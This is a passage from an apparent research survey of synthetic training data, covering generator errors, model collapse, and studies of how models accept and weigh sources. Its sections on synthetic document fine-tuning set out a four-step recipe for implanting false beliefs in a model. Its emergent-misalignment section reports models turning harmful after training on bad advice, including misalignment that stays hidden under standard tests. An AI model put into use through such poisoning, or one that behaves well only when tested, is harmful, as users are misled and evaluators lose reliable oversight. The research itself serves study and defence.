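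OLMoE kept its precision because web text covers many of these subjects. It made 10,581 supported claims and 2,459 contradicted ones, while the SYNTH model made 960 and 596. If each supported claim earns one point and each contradicted claim loses a fixed number of points, the SYNTH model scores higher only when the penalty is more than about 5 points. A penalty that high might be appropriate for medical advice, but few other uses would justify it.

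The researchers excluded refusals from the precision figures because the automatic scoring splits refusals into claims too. Most of these claims are about what the model knows rather than about the subject, and many count as supported. Including refusals would have raised the SYNTH model's precision on the new subjects from 61.7% to 76.7%.

The 20% of questions that call for a refusal, correction or hedge probably taught the model to decline. However, *It's All Training* doesn't report results for a model trained without them, and OLMoE differs in too many other ways to serve as that comparison.

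### Separating the effects of the data

To find out whether the gains came from the data, the researchers trained two more 600M-parameter models with the same design and number of training steps. One was trained on about 17 passes through the English Wikipedia, and the other on educational PDF documents. Neither could give valid multiple-choice answers at first, so they fine-tuned both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions.

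The SYNTH model averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests, compared with 26.1% for the Wikipedia model and 25.1% for the PDF model. On eight tests with open-ended questions, the SYNTH model scored 24.3%, the Wikipedia model 10.2% and the PDF model 13.5%. This fits the earlier evidence that training on varied restatements of a text works better than repeating the same text.

Some of the difference may come from training on question answering, which SYNTH provides throughout. The two other models were still near chance on the general-knowledge test MMLU after fine-tuning, so they may have learned more than their answers showed. The researchers don't report factual precision for the Wikipedia model, which would be the most useful comparison for truthfulness because it was trained on the same articles in their original form.

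In another experiment, the researchers retrained the 600M model on the same questions and answers without the reasoning traces. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 42.6% to 33.5%, and its score on a nuclear engineering test fell from 45% to 35%. Average accuracy on five tests of factual recall changed by only half a point. On ConflictQA, which tests reasoning from a supplied text, the model trained without traces scored 3.9 points higher.

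One possible explanation is that a trace lets the model check for a common misconception before it answers, which wouldn't help it recall a name or date. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these differences could be chance. But a 9.1-point drop across TruthfulQA's 817 questions is too large for a few unlucky questions to explain.

Pleias reports that most of the 350M model's scores fall significantly when users turn off its reasoning traces, especially for recalling encyclopedic facts. This is compatible with the previous result because a model that has always practiced recalling facts through a trace may struggle without one, while a model that never saw traces can learn to answer directly.

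Recall was poor with or without traces. With traces, the 600M model correctly answered 1.9% of SimpleQA questions and 24.0% of TriviaQA questions. Lin and colleagues' WikiExpert scored 23.5% and 68.5%, but it is a much larger model that had already been trained on web text, and SYNTH's seeds amount to less than 1% of the articles used to train WikiExpert. A small model can therefore be fairly precise about selected subjects but unable to answer most questions.

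### Whether the certainty markers mean anything

The researchers also tested whether the models learned to use the confidence symbols sensibly. They counted the high- and low-confidence symbols in each trace and grouped the answers by which kind was more common. The table shows the average share of claims that Wikipedia supported, with undecided claims counted as wrong.

| Model | Mostly high-confidence symbols | Mostly low-confidence symbols |
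|---|---|---|
| 56M | 17% | 17% |
| 350M | 35% | 25% |
| 600M | 44% | 40% |
| 13B | 50% | 41% |

The symbols tracked accuracy in the three larger models but not in the smallest (56M). The accuracy gap was 10 points for the 350M model but only 4 for the 600M model, so it didn't grow steadily with size. All four models made fewer claims after an uncertain trace, with a drop of about 15–20% in the larger three and from 11.7 claims to 10.6 in the 56M model.

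The symbols carried some information, which is somewhat surprising because the answer model chose them with access to the passages. Perhaps the trained models learned to associate low confidence with the kinds of questions that tended to get a hedged answer or a refusal.

Refusals may also account for part of the gap. The scoring turns a remark such as "I'm not sure" into a claim about the speaker and usually counts that claim as undecided. According to *It's All Training*, these claims probably make the gaps look slightly smaller, but could make them look larger if refusals mostly follow uncertain traces.

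The symbols are still of limited use to a reader. Even when the 13B model's traces were mostly confident, Wikipedia supported only half of its claims. The test also compares whole answers, so it doesn't show whether an individual date marked with a filled circle is more likely to be right than one marked with an empty circle.

### Adapting the model to telecommunications

Pleias used the same process to teach the 600M model about telecommunications. The source texts were about 3 million tokens from Wikipedia and 90 million from the technical standards of 3GPP, the organization that sets the rules for mobile networks. Pleias generated 10 examples per paragraph instead of 100, which produced about 460 million tokens.

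Fine-tuning on this data raised the model's accuracy on TeleQnA, a telecommunications test, from 41.6% to 56.7%. The share of supported claims in its answers about the standards rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. Much of the improvement came from technical details and acronyms. The original model had often invented plausible but wrong expansions for acronyms, a serious fault in a field that uses so many.

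The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 grade answers to 50 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The original model scored 27.8, a version fine-tuned on the Wikipedia material alone scored 58.7, and a version that also used the standards scored 67.8. The small Wikipedia portion alone therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain. The grades also covered reasoning and answer quality, so some of the improvement may have come from better-written answers rather than more knowledge.

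More than 60% of the adapted model's claims about the standards still lacked support, so an engineer would need to check them. *It's All Training* also doesn't report whether the model became less accurate on other subjects. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest this is a risk when developers fine-tune a model on unfamiliar facts.

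## Errors added by the generating model

A generating model can generate false statements about a passage even when the passage is correct. Checking removes some of these errors. The effect of the remaining errors on the trained model depends largely on whether many examples repeat the same mistake.

### From a correct passage to a false example

Take the invented passage about the Skerrow lighthouse again, and suppose it ends with one more sentence: "A storm may have damaged the tower in 1902." A generating model could go wrong in at least five ways:

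| Error | Generated sentence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | "Sailors could see the lamp from 20 miles away." | The passage doesn't mention the lamp's range. |
| Lost qualification | "The Skerrow lighthouse has an oil lamp." | The lamp burned oil only until 1931. |
| Merged entities | "Ada Renwick designed the lighthouse at Port Lorne." | She designed a lighthouse at Skerrow and planned a harbor at Port Lorne. |
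| Wrong inference from two true statements | "Renwick's success at Port Lorne won her the Skerrow job." | She did both jobs, but nothing in the passage connects them. |
| False certainty | "A storm damaged the tower in 1902." | The passage has "may have". |

Lost qualifications and false certainty are probably the hardest to spot, because almost every word in the new sentence matches the passage.

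Sometimes the instructions cause the error. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) describes 2,676 synthetic conversations about studying abroad. A program filled question templates with random details, such as countries and degrees. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, then answered in the role of an experienced adviser. One question was about a master's degree in data science at Harvard Medical School. The school offers no such degree, but Gemini made up entry requirements for it.

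### Measured error rates

In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model look for factual errors in 10,000 real web documents and in 10,000 synthetic ones from each of two runs. The last column leaves out documents with nothing to check, such as opinion pieces and private diaries.

| Documents | Nothing to check | No error found | Error found | Errors among checkable documents |
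|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 31.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Synthetic, smaller run | 34.4% | 50.5% | 15.1% | 23.0% |
| Synthetic, larger run | 31.9% | 59.4% | 8.7% | 12.7% |

This generator writes new documents instead of restating its sources, which gives it many chances to invent facts. It turned a forum post recommending cafés in San Diego into an article that put almost half of the city's coffee shops on a single avenue. It also wrote a sports article in which Frank Lampard played for Chelsea in a Champions League final in Lisbon in 2007. Lisbon hosted the final in 2014, and Chelsea did not play in it.

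The larger run had five times as much real text to learn from, which Yang and colleagues credit for the lower error rate. But its generator also started from a model with much more training, so the extra text may not be the only reason.

The judge received only the document, so it had to rely on its own knowledge to find errors. It probably missed many, given that the German newspaper's test found faults in more than a third of Wikipedia articles. It also made at least one doubtful objection, faulting a text for placing UHU, a German glue brand, in the Netherlands when the text placed only the brand's owner there. The gap between the error rates for real and synthetic documents is more reliable than either rate alone, since the same judge scored both.

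EntiGraph stays closer to its source, because its prompts give the generating model the document they ask about. Yang reports that the researchers hand-labeled 150 random sentences from its output. About 53% were subjective, and the source articles supported 94.4% of the rest (95% confidence interval 89–99%), which leaves about four unsupported sentences out of 70. The articles were fairly easy for GPT-4 Turbo, and Yang warns that the model might make up more when given a research paper.

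This rate isn't directly comparable to the per-document rates, because a text with 20 factual sentences would have a 68% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence if the errors occurred at random. Some unsupported sentences may still be true.

In the study-abroad data, 11 of 40 randomly chosen answers (27.5%) contained a clear error, and a looser count gave 16. With so few answers, the true rate of clear errors could be anywhere from 16% to 43%. The counts also depend on a single judge model, and nobody checked its judgments. Gemini wrote the answers without a reference text. The dataset passed all its automatic format checks and contained no duplicate conversations, but none of the checks tested factual accuracy.

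### When errors spread and when they wash out

When a model has seen many statements of a fact, the probability it gives each version roughly matches how often that version appears in the training text. The same number of errors therefore does more harm when the errors match. Suppose 100 examples give the year when the Skerrow lamp switched to electricity. If 40 give 1931 and the other 60 each give a different wrong year, the model will treat 1931 as by far the most likely answer. If all 60 give the same wrong year, 1913, the model will learn 1913.

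Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by setting the error rate themselves. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, replaced the names with fictional ones, and simulated sources that each had a different mix of right and wrong facts. They then used templates to generate 10 million paragraphs from these sources and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old model, on them. With 100 sources that each had only 20% of the facts right and made errors independently, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly.

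The model did this well only when it always gave its most probable answer, which works like a vote among the sources. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was right about as often as a single source. The same trained model can therefore be much better than its sources or no better, depending on how a developer has it choose its answers.

One hundred examples generated from a passage by one model are closer to one source than to 100. A generating model with a misconception will tend to repeat it across examples, just as each simulated source repeated its own mistakes in everything it wrote. Mistakes that vary from run to run, such as a miscopied number, are more likely to cancel out. Using several generating models should help, but they may share misconceptions if they were trained on the same web pages.

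Abreu and colleagues accept that people's errors are rarely independent, and they describe another way for a model to surpass its sources. Take two sources, a and b, and a model that simply reproduces their mixture. It can beat both only if the average of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

over the test questions is positive. Here r is how likely a source is to be right about a question, and g is the share of the training text on that question that it wrote. Each source has to write more about the subjects it knows better. In the experiments, individual sources knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but a model trained on enough of them was still highly accurate if they rarely wrote about anything else. For synthetic data, this is an argument for assigning each subject to the generating model that handles it best.

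The harm done by wrong labels also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. *Who Said What* (2017) describes a program that learned to read handwritten digits after 80% of the training labels were randomly changed to a wrong digit. It misread only 8.23% of new digits, compared with 1.01% after training on correct labels. The right label still appeared on 20% of the images of each digit, while each of the nine wrong labels appeared on only about 9%. *Knowledge Distillation with Noisy Labels for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) reports much more damage on language tasks. With half the labels wrong, average scores fell by about 25% for both the large teacher models and the smaller students that learned from them. Most of these tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the wrong labels agree with one another more often. By the same logic, wrong answers to synthetic yes-or-no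 questions may do more harm than wrong dates.

Errors may also matter less when an example mainly teaches a method. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing or correcting the wrong answers in a set of synthetic grade-school math solutions made little difference to the trained model. A model can still learn how to set up a problem from a solution with an arithmetic slip, but it learns only a false fact from a sentence that gives the wrong year.

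### A model that became worse than its starting point

Hosen fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the study-abroad conversations and compared the result with the original model on 50 new questions. A judge model preferred the original's answer for 23 questions and the fine-tuned model's for 9. Hosen then checked disputed answers on sensitive subjects against official sources and found that the fine-tuned model had made four confident errors on questions where the original had made none.

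All four errors resemble ones in the training data. For example, one training answer told international students that they might qualify for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, after 12 months in the country. The fine-tuned model put the wait at six months. These students generally don't qualify, and their visas require them to have separate health cover. The model had learned the false rule but not the number, so searching the training data for the model's exact sentence would not have found the cause.

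Hosen audited only answers that the judge had already scored differently, so the four errors don't show how common such mistakes are. They also may not all come from copying, because Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can make a model hallucinate about other things. To tell the difference, Hosen suggests testing whether the model also got worse on subjects where the training answers were correct.

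On one standard measure, similarity to the reference answers, the fine-tuned model scored misleadingly higher than the original model because Gemini had also written the reference answers.

Yang and colleagues' results were better, even though many of their synthetic documents contained errors. In the smaller run, 37.5% of the training used synthetic documents and the rest used real ones. The model averaged 50.0% accuracy on six question-answering tests, compared with 47.7% for a model that trained for equally long by repeating the real documents. In the larger run, the gain was only 0.8 points. Raising the amount of synthetic text from 75 billion to 100 billion tokens in the smaller run lowered the scores on most of the question-answering tests, although the model kept getting better at predicting ordinary text.

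These models were trained from scratch on too little real text, so even flawed documents could improve them. Mistral 7B already gave good advice about studying abroad, so flawed documents could do more harm to its answers.

### Rewritten web text that raised TruthfulQA scores

In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B treat web pages as rough drafts and write improved versions, a method they call REWIRE. They prompted the model for more in-depth reasoning and a result no shorter than the draft, which encourages it to add material. One draft was spam made of random words around the phrase "insert excel into onenote". The model turned it into a tutorial with three methods, and none of the steps could have come from the draft.

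A classifier then kept the top 10% of the rewritten pages. It looked for text that resembled helpful explanations and did not check whether the content was true. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of good web text and rewritten text, and compared them with models that had trained for equally long on the web text alone:

| Model size and test | Web text only | Web and rewritten text |
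|---|---|---|
| 3B, TruthfulQA, single true answer | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 3B, TruthfulQA, several true answers | 0.324 | 0.355 |
| 3B, world knowledge | 0.440 | 0.457 |
| 7B, TruthfulQA, single true answer | 0.234 | 0.266 |
| 7B, TruthfulQA, several true answers | 0.361 | 0.406 |
| 7B, world knowledge | 0.513 | 0.543 |

The first version of TruthfulQA counts how often the model gives the one true answer the highest probability. The second measures how much of the model's probability goes to true answers.

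Every score rose, so the additions did no visible harm on average. But TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, which a 70B chat model has mostly learned to avoid. The model's rewrites could easily contain fewer misconceptions than web text but more invented details about obscure subjects, and TruthfulQA would measure only the drop in misconceptions. Models can also score higher on its multiple-choice versions by learning which answers look true.

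The world-knowledge score averages seven tests, including MMLU. The 7B model's MMLU score, reported separately, rose from 32.6% to 44.7%. If all seven tests count equally, MMLU could account for more than half of the gain in the world-knowledge score.

More real text might have produced the same improvement in truthfulness. Nguyen and colleagues trained a 7B model on twice as much web text, and it scored only 35.6% on MMLU, so rewriting helped more on that benchmark than extra web pages did. They don't report that model's TruthfulQA score. They acknowledge that their method could add hallucinations to the training data, and suggest filtering the rewritten text for truthfulness.

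### Model collapse

If each new model learns mainly from the previous one's output, errors can build up over generations. Shumailov and colleagues, who named this *model collapse*, distinguish two stages. Early on, a model loses rare content, which is easy to miss because its overall performance may appear to improve. Later, it confuses concepts and its output loses most of its variety. In a 2024 experiment, after nine rounds of training on generated text, a model responded to a prompt about church architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

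Chance alone can cause the early losses. Suppose one in 1,000 texts mentions a minor lighthouse, and each generation learns from 1,000 texts written by the previous generation. The chance that none of the first 1,000 texts mentions the lighthouse is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and in that case later generations have no way to learn about it. In the simplest mathematical version, each generation fits a bell curve to M random samples from the previous curve. After n generations, the expected squared distance from the original curve is roughly proportional to n/M, so larger samples slow the drift but don't stop it. Real models add errors of their own because they never fit their training text perfectly.

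Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't throw away their old data each time they train a model. When the researchers kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. In the lighthouse example, every generation would still have the original text to learn from.

Generating examples from reference texts offers similar protection, because each example starts from the original passage rather than an earlier example. This protection weakens as model-written text enters the reference texts. Keeping real data also doesn't remove false statements that models have added to it. To remove those, developers have to check generated text against a source before training on it. This catches many errors, but a checker with the same misconceptions as the generating model would keep missing the same ones.

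### Whether wrong answers damage behavior more widely

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Fine-tuning on wrong advice also made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Some of the obviously wrong answers were absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones included more technical detail. Both kinds of wrong answer caused misalignment. The subtle errors had a slightly larger effect, which is a concern because they are also the most likely to pass a check.

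The effect appears in OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, as well as in GPT-4o. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes tests of OLMo on 44 questions. Before OLMo was fine-tuned, a judge model rated fewer than 5% of its answers as misaligned. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, the rate was above 40%. Questions about safety and harm produced the most misaligned answers, but the model also did worse on questions about its worldview and about everyday relationships.

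The form of the training data matters as well as its content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the prompts, for example by rewriting them as requests for advice, could greatly change the size of the effect.

Mixing in good examples may hide the problem instead of solving it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice mixed in various proportions with helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model looked well behaved in standard tests. But when prompts used a beginner framing, misaligned answers became more common as the share of bad advice increased.

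The advice in these experiments was deliberately wrong, and much of it was dangerous. Accidental errors in encyclopedia questions are usually rarer and less harmful. None of these experiments tested whether a few thousand wrong dates would affect a model's general behavior, but it seems unlikely. Hosen's data is a closer match, because it consists of advice, more than a quarter of the sampled answers were wrong, and some of the errors could hurt a student who believed them. Hosen tested only the quality of the advice. A developer who trains a model on generated medical, legal or financial advice should also test its general behavior, with some test questions worded like the training data.

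## How models come to accept repeated statements, and whether the source matters

Training on generated text can teach a model false statements as well as true ones. Researchers use false statements to study how models come to accept what they are trained on, because the source of a false belief is easy to identify. If a model's answer after training is that cakes bake at about 350°F, it probably learned that earlier, but an answer of 450°F almost certainly came from the new text.

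### Teaching a model something false

Rowan Wang and colleagues described a method for this, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in April 2025. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined it and tested how firmly models held the new beliefs. Their version has four steps:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences.
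2. Have a model list kinds of documents that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, think of specific documents of each kind, and write them.
3. Have a model criticize and revise each document.
4. Mix the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and train a model to predict the next word in all of them.

The description in step 1 serves as the reference text, and the rest of the procedure resembles the methods developers use to teach true facts. In most of the experiments, Slocum and colleagues taught Llama 3.3 70B one claim at a time, using 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 web pages. The generated documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens per claim, and cost about $80 to write. Each generated document began with a fixed marker. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim when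 answering unrelated questions.

They tested 24 false claims of four kinds:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
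| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

### Testing the depth of a belief

A model could repeat a sentence from its training without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues measured *belief depth*, which is how much a model treats a taught claim like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

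For the false baking temperature, the related tasks included programming a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Someone who believed that ovens normally run at 450°F would answer all three differently, and the trained models generally did too, except when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. Models that had only read the claim in their system message also used it widely. AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights to replace a single fact, mostly failed to make models use the claim in related tasks.

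The difference between training a model on a claim and putting the claim in its system message was clearer when the researchers challenged the model. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had the claim only in their system message often gave it up. The trained models usually kept it, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was true.

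Longer reasoning did little to make a model reject false claims it had been taught. Slocum and colleagues taught six false claims to Qwen 3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still answered 450°F.

Models accepted claims that contradicted basic science only in some contexts. A model trained on a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

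The researchers trained a probe on the models' internal representations of ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the false claims the models had been taught. The probe mostly classified these claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that appeared only in the system message, which models often abandoned under pressure, so this result is weak evidence of deep belief.

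A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the same way. The researchers trained new probes to separate true statements from false ones across these and other topics, each time leaving out the topic to be tested. The probes identified most of the false claims as false, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. A claim that a probe identifies as false may still be one of the model's beliefs, because the probe could be detecting something other than falsehood. For example, the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

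"Belief" here covers several behaviors that don't always occur together. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a forum post that replicates some of Wang's results, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and that the main difficulty is measuring these tendencies. Slocum and colleagues excluded answers that their judge model labeled ambiguous, so their scores don't count cases where a model avoided taking a side.

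Training a model on a false claim can also change its other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports using probes to check related beliefs and unrelated ones that should have stayed the same. In a 3B model, related beliefs shifted as expected, but some unrelated ones shifted too. An 8B model kept its unrelated beliefs more reliably, but the related ones didn't always change much. A developer who trains a model on a correction should therefore test whether related beliefs changed and unrelated ones stayed the same.

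### Quantity, variety and plausibility

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about a claim. Models usually began to accept the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, they asserted the more plausible claims in most direct tests. With more documents, acceptance of claims that contradict basic knowledge kept rising, as did scores on a harder test in which the model saw detailed accounts of both the true and the false version.

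Repeating a smaller set of documents can work almost as well as using a larger one. When the researchers held the amount of training constant, they could use far fewer different documents for plausible claims without weakening the model's belief. But for one claim that contradicted basic knowledge, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered acceptance from 80% to 50%.

Varying the documents had little effect on how well a model answered direct questions about the claim, but a large effect on how well it reasoned with it. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many different prompts they used to write them. A model trained on paraphrases of the original description could repeat the claim about as well as one trained on varied documents, but was much worse at applying it to related subjects. Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies had shown that varied wording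 helps a model recall a fact. This experiment suggests that presenting a fact in varied settings helps the model apply it.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that were vague, contradicted the description in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened the model's belief considerably. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less.

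The model's existing knowledge affected how easily it accepted a claim. Before any training, the researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure how much probability the model gave to the false answers. These probabilities predicted the results of most later tests fairly well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well.

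True claims that a model rates as implausible may be equally hard to teach. If so, correcting an entrenched misconception would take more training text than teaching a new fact about an obscure lighthouse, and a developer could use the same multiple-choice test to find out which corrections need the most text.

### Learning which source to trust

Readers usually give more weight to a source that has been right before. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn to do this from ordinary training, without being told which source is reliable.

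The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random strings, or *aliases*. In short statements, they told the model whom an alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two tags, each representing a different source. The tags were also random strings, but they are called "GOOD" and "BAD" here for clarity.

In the first stage, the model, Pythia 2.8B, trained on statements and on questions with answers, all as separate examples. One statement might be "GOOD xyz Cleopatra", which identifies the alias xyz as Cleopatra, and a question elsewhere in the data might ask what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". That answer fits Cleopatra, so a model that has learned the statement can predict the answer more easily. The BAD statements didn't help with prediction because the answers didn't fit the people they named. For example, one might identify an alias as Socrates,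 while an answer elsewhere said that the person with that alias lived in the United Kingdom.

In the second stage, the model trained only on statements about new aliases. For example, it read "GOOD bgn Darwin", which means that bgn stands for Darwin, but saw no questions about bgn. Statements about other new aliases had the BAD tag, although they were now just as correct. The researchers then asked the model questions such as what bgn did.

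The model answered more of these questions correctly when the alias had the GOOD tag. The first stage had changed how much it learned from each source, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently and it learned to predict both kinds of statement equally well.

One possible explanation involves the direction in which training moves the weights. Training on a statement s changes the model's error on a question q by approximately

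−η × ⟨g_s, g_q⟩

where η is the learning rate, g_s and g_q are the gradients for the statement and the question, and ⟨ , ⟩ measures how far they point the same way. (A gradient is the direction in which a change in the weights would raise the error fastest, and training moves the opposite way.) If the two gradients agree, learning that bgn is Darwin also makes "Scientist" a more likely answer to the question about bgn. After the first stage, the gradients for new GOOD statements agreed more with those for their questions than the gradients for new BAD statements did. This shows how the effect could work, but not why ordinary training produces it.

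The data was artificial, and the effect was small. The effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it grew as the tags became better predictors of which statements were correct. When statements with either tag were correct half the time, the model treated the tags alike. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with a new tag than with GOOD, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Part of what the model learned may have been to discount statements tagged BAD rather than to trust those tagged GOOD.

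### Why famous names made no difference

Slocum and colleagues tested whether attributing claims to credible sources affects how readily models accept them. They had Claude make small changes to their finished documents, so that one version attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular. Models accepted the false claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday wording reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the cause.

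This is compatible with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result. Their tags predicted which statements would help with other training examples, and the model had many chances to learn this. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, each model saw only one version of the documents, and nothing in that version showed that claims from a famous university were more useful than others.

A document can also name a source without coming from it. Hoaxes on the web mention Harvard and NASA too, so a model may have learned during pretraining that such names are weak evidence of a page's accuracy. A tag that appears on every statement from one source, and on no others, is a much clearer signal of where a statement came from.

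Using many documents could also hide a small effect of the source. Suppose a model accepts a claim after 5,000 documents from credible sources, and a document from an unknown source counts for half as much. The model would then need 10,000 documents from unknown sources, and 40,000 would be enough from either kind of source. Slocum and colleagues compared the versions using their full set of documents, so a difference might still appear with 3,000.

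### Choosing between documents in the prompt

A model might judge sources better when the documents are in its prompt. *The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy Test; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined this with 600 invented agencies, crimes and disasters. GPT-4o wrote documents about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy texts. Each document had a web address or was marked as having an unknown source. The prompts told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents.

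The table shows how often three models failed. The ranges cover different sources or pairs of sources.

| Task | Correct response | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question when only an unreliable document has the answer | Decline | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Answer when a reliable and an unreliable document disagree | Use the reliable one | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
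| Summarize a subject from a reliable and an unreliable document | Leave out the unreliable one's facts | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

When asked, all the models could identify the better sources, but they often didn't apply that judgment. While planning one summary, Gemini labeled a document as fan fiction that needed corroboration. It then included a grant program that appeared only in that document.

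When documents disagreed, models usually followed the better one. When nothing contradicted an unreliable document, most models nearly always repeated what it said, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at this task, did so about half the time. This matters for training data because nothing else in the data may contradict a false claim about an obscure subject. The results for the third task depended heavily on Reddit, which models trusted much more than the other unreliable sources. Reddit posts are sometimes right, so treating them all as errors is slightly too strict.

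Newer models were also poor at judging sources in a larger test. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a real news site gave a figure, which was the correct answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and asked again. A model that weighs sources should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. Every model did so in only 51–52% of comparisons between two sites, where chance is 50%.

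The models responded about twice as strongly to a site's popularity as to its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing sources. It helped somewhat to ask a model to rate the site's reliability before it answered again. These ratings correlated moderately with expert ratings (0.41), but the models only partly followed their own ratings.

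In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found clearer preferences when they compared different kinds of source. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, place or thing. Most models favored government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Sources probably mattered more here because the models had no earlier knowledge of the subjects, and because an agency differs more obviously from an anonymous account than one news site does from another.

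Repetition overturned these preferences. When the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models chose it over the government's, even though the same user was named both times. Repeating the table moved the probability of the answer by an average of 30 percentage points, while naming two different users above a single copy moved it by only 6. The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text, not to agreement between independent people. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the *illusory truth effect* in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

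They reduced the problem with a form of distillation. A copy of Gemma 3 4B trained to give the same answers as the original model had given without repetition, by minimizing

L = 0.2 × KL(p ‖ q) + 0.8 × KL(p ‖ q′)

Here p gives the original model's probabilities for the two answers when nothing is repeated. The new model's probabilities are q for the same prompt and q′ when one table appears twice. The second term penalizes the new model for changing its answer because of the repetition. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this method cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. It makes a model more consistent, but a model that started out trusting the wrong source will keep doing so.

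Models also differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports giving four models wrong answers from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, GPT's only from 7.4% to 9.6%, and Qwen's stayed at about 27%. A source that is right 90% of the time deserves some trust, so a high rate isn't necessarily bad judgment.

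### Labeling training text with its source

Ordinary pretraining removes most information about where a document came from, so a model has to infer the source from the style. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that labeling the text might help.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text. The model used the address to predict the document but didn't train on predicting the address. For the last 10% of training, they removed the addresses so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten tests when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the ordinary way.

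With this final stage, a 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7%, a score that ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. The model trained on more text scored 37.8%, so the gain may reflect more efficient learning rather than better judgment about sources. Each version was also trained only once.

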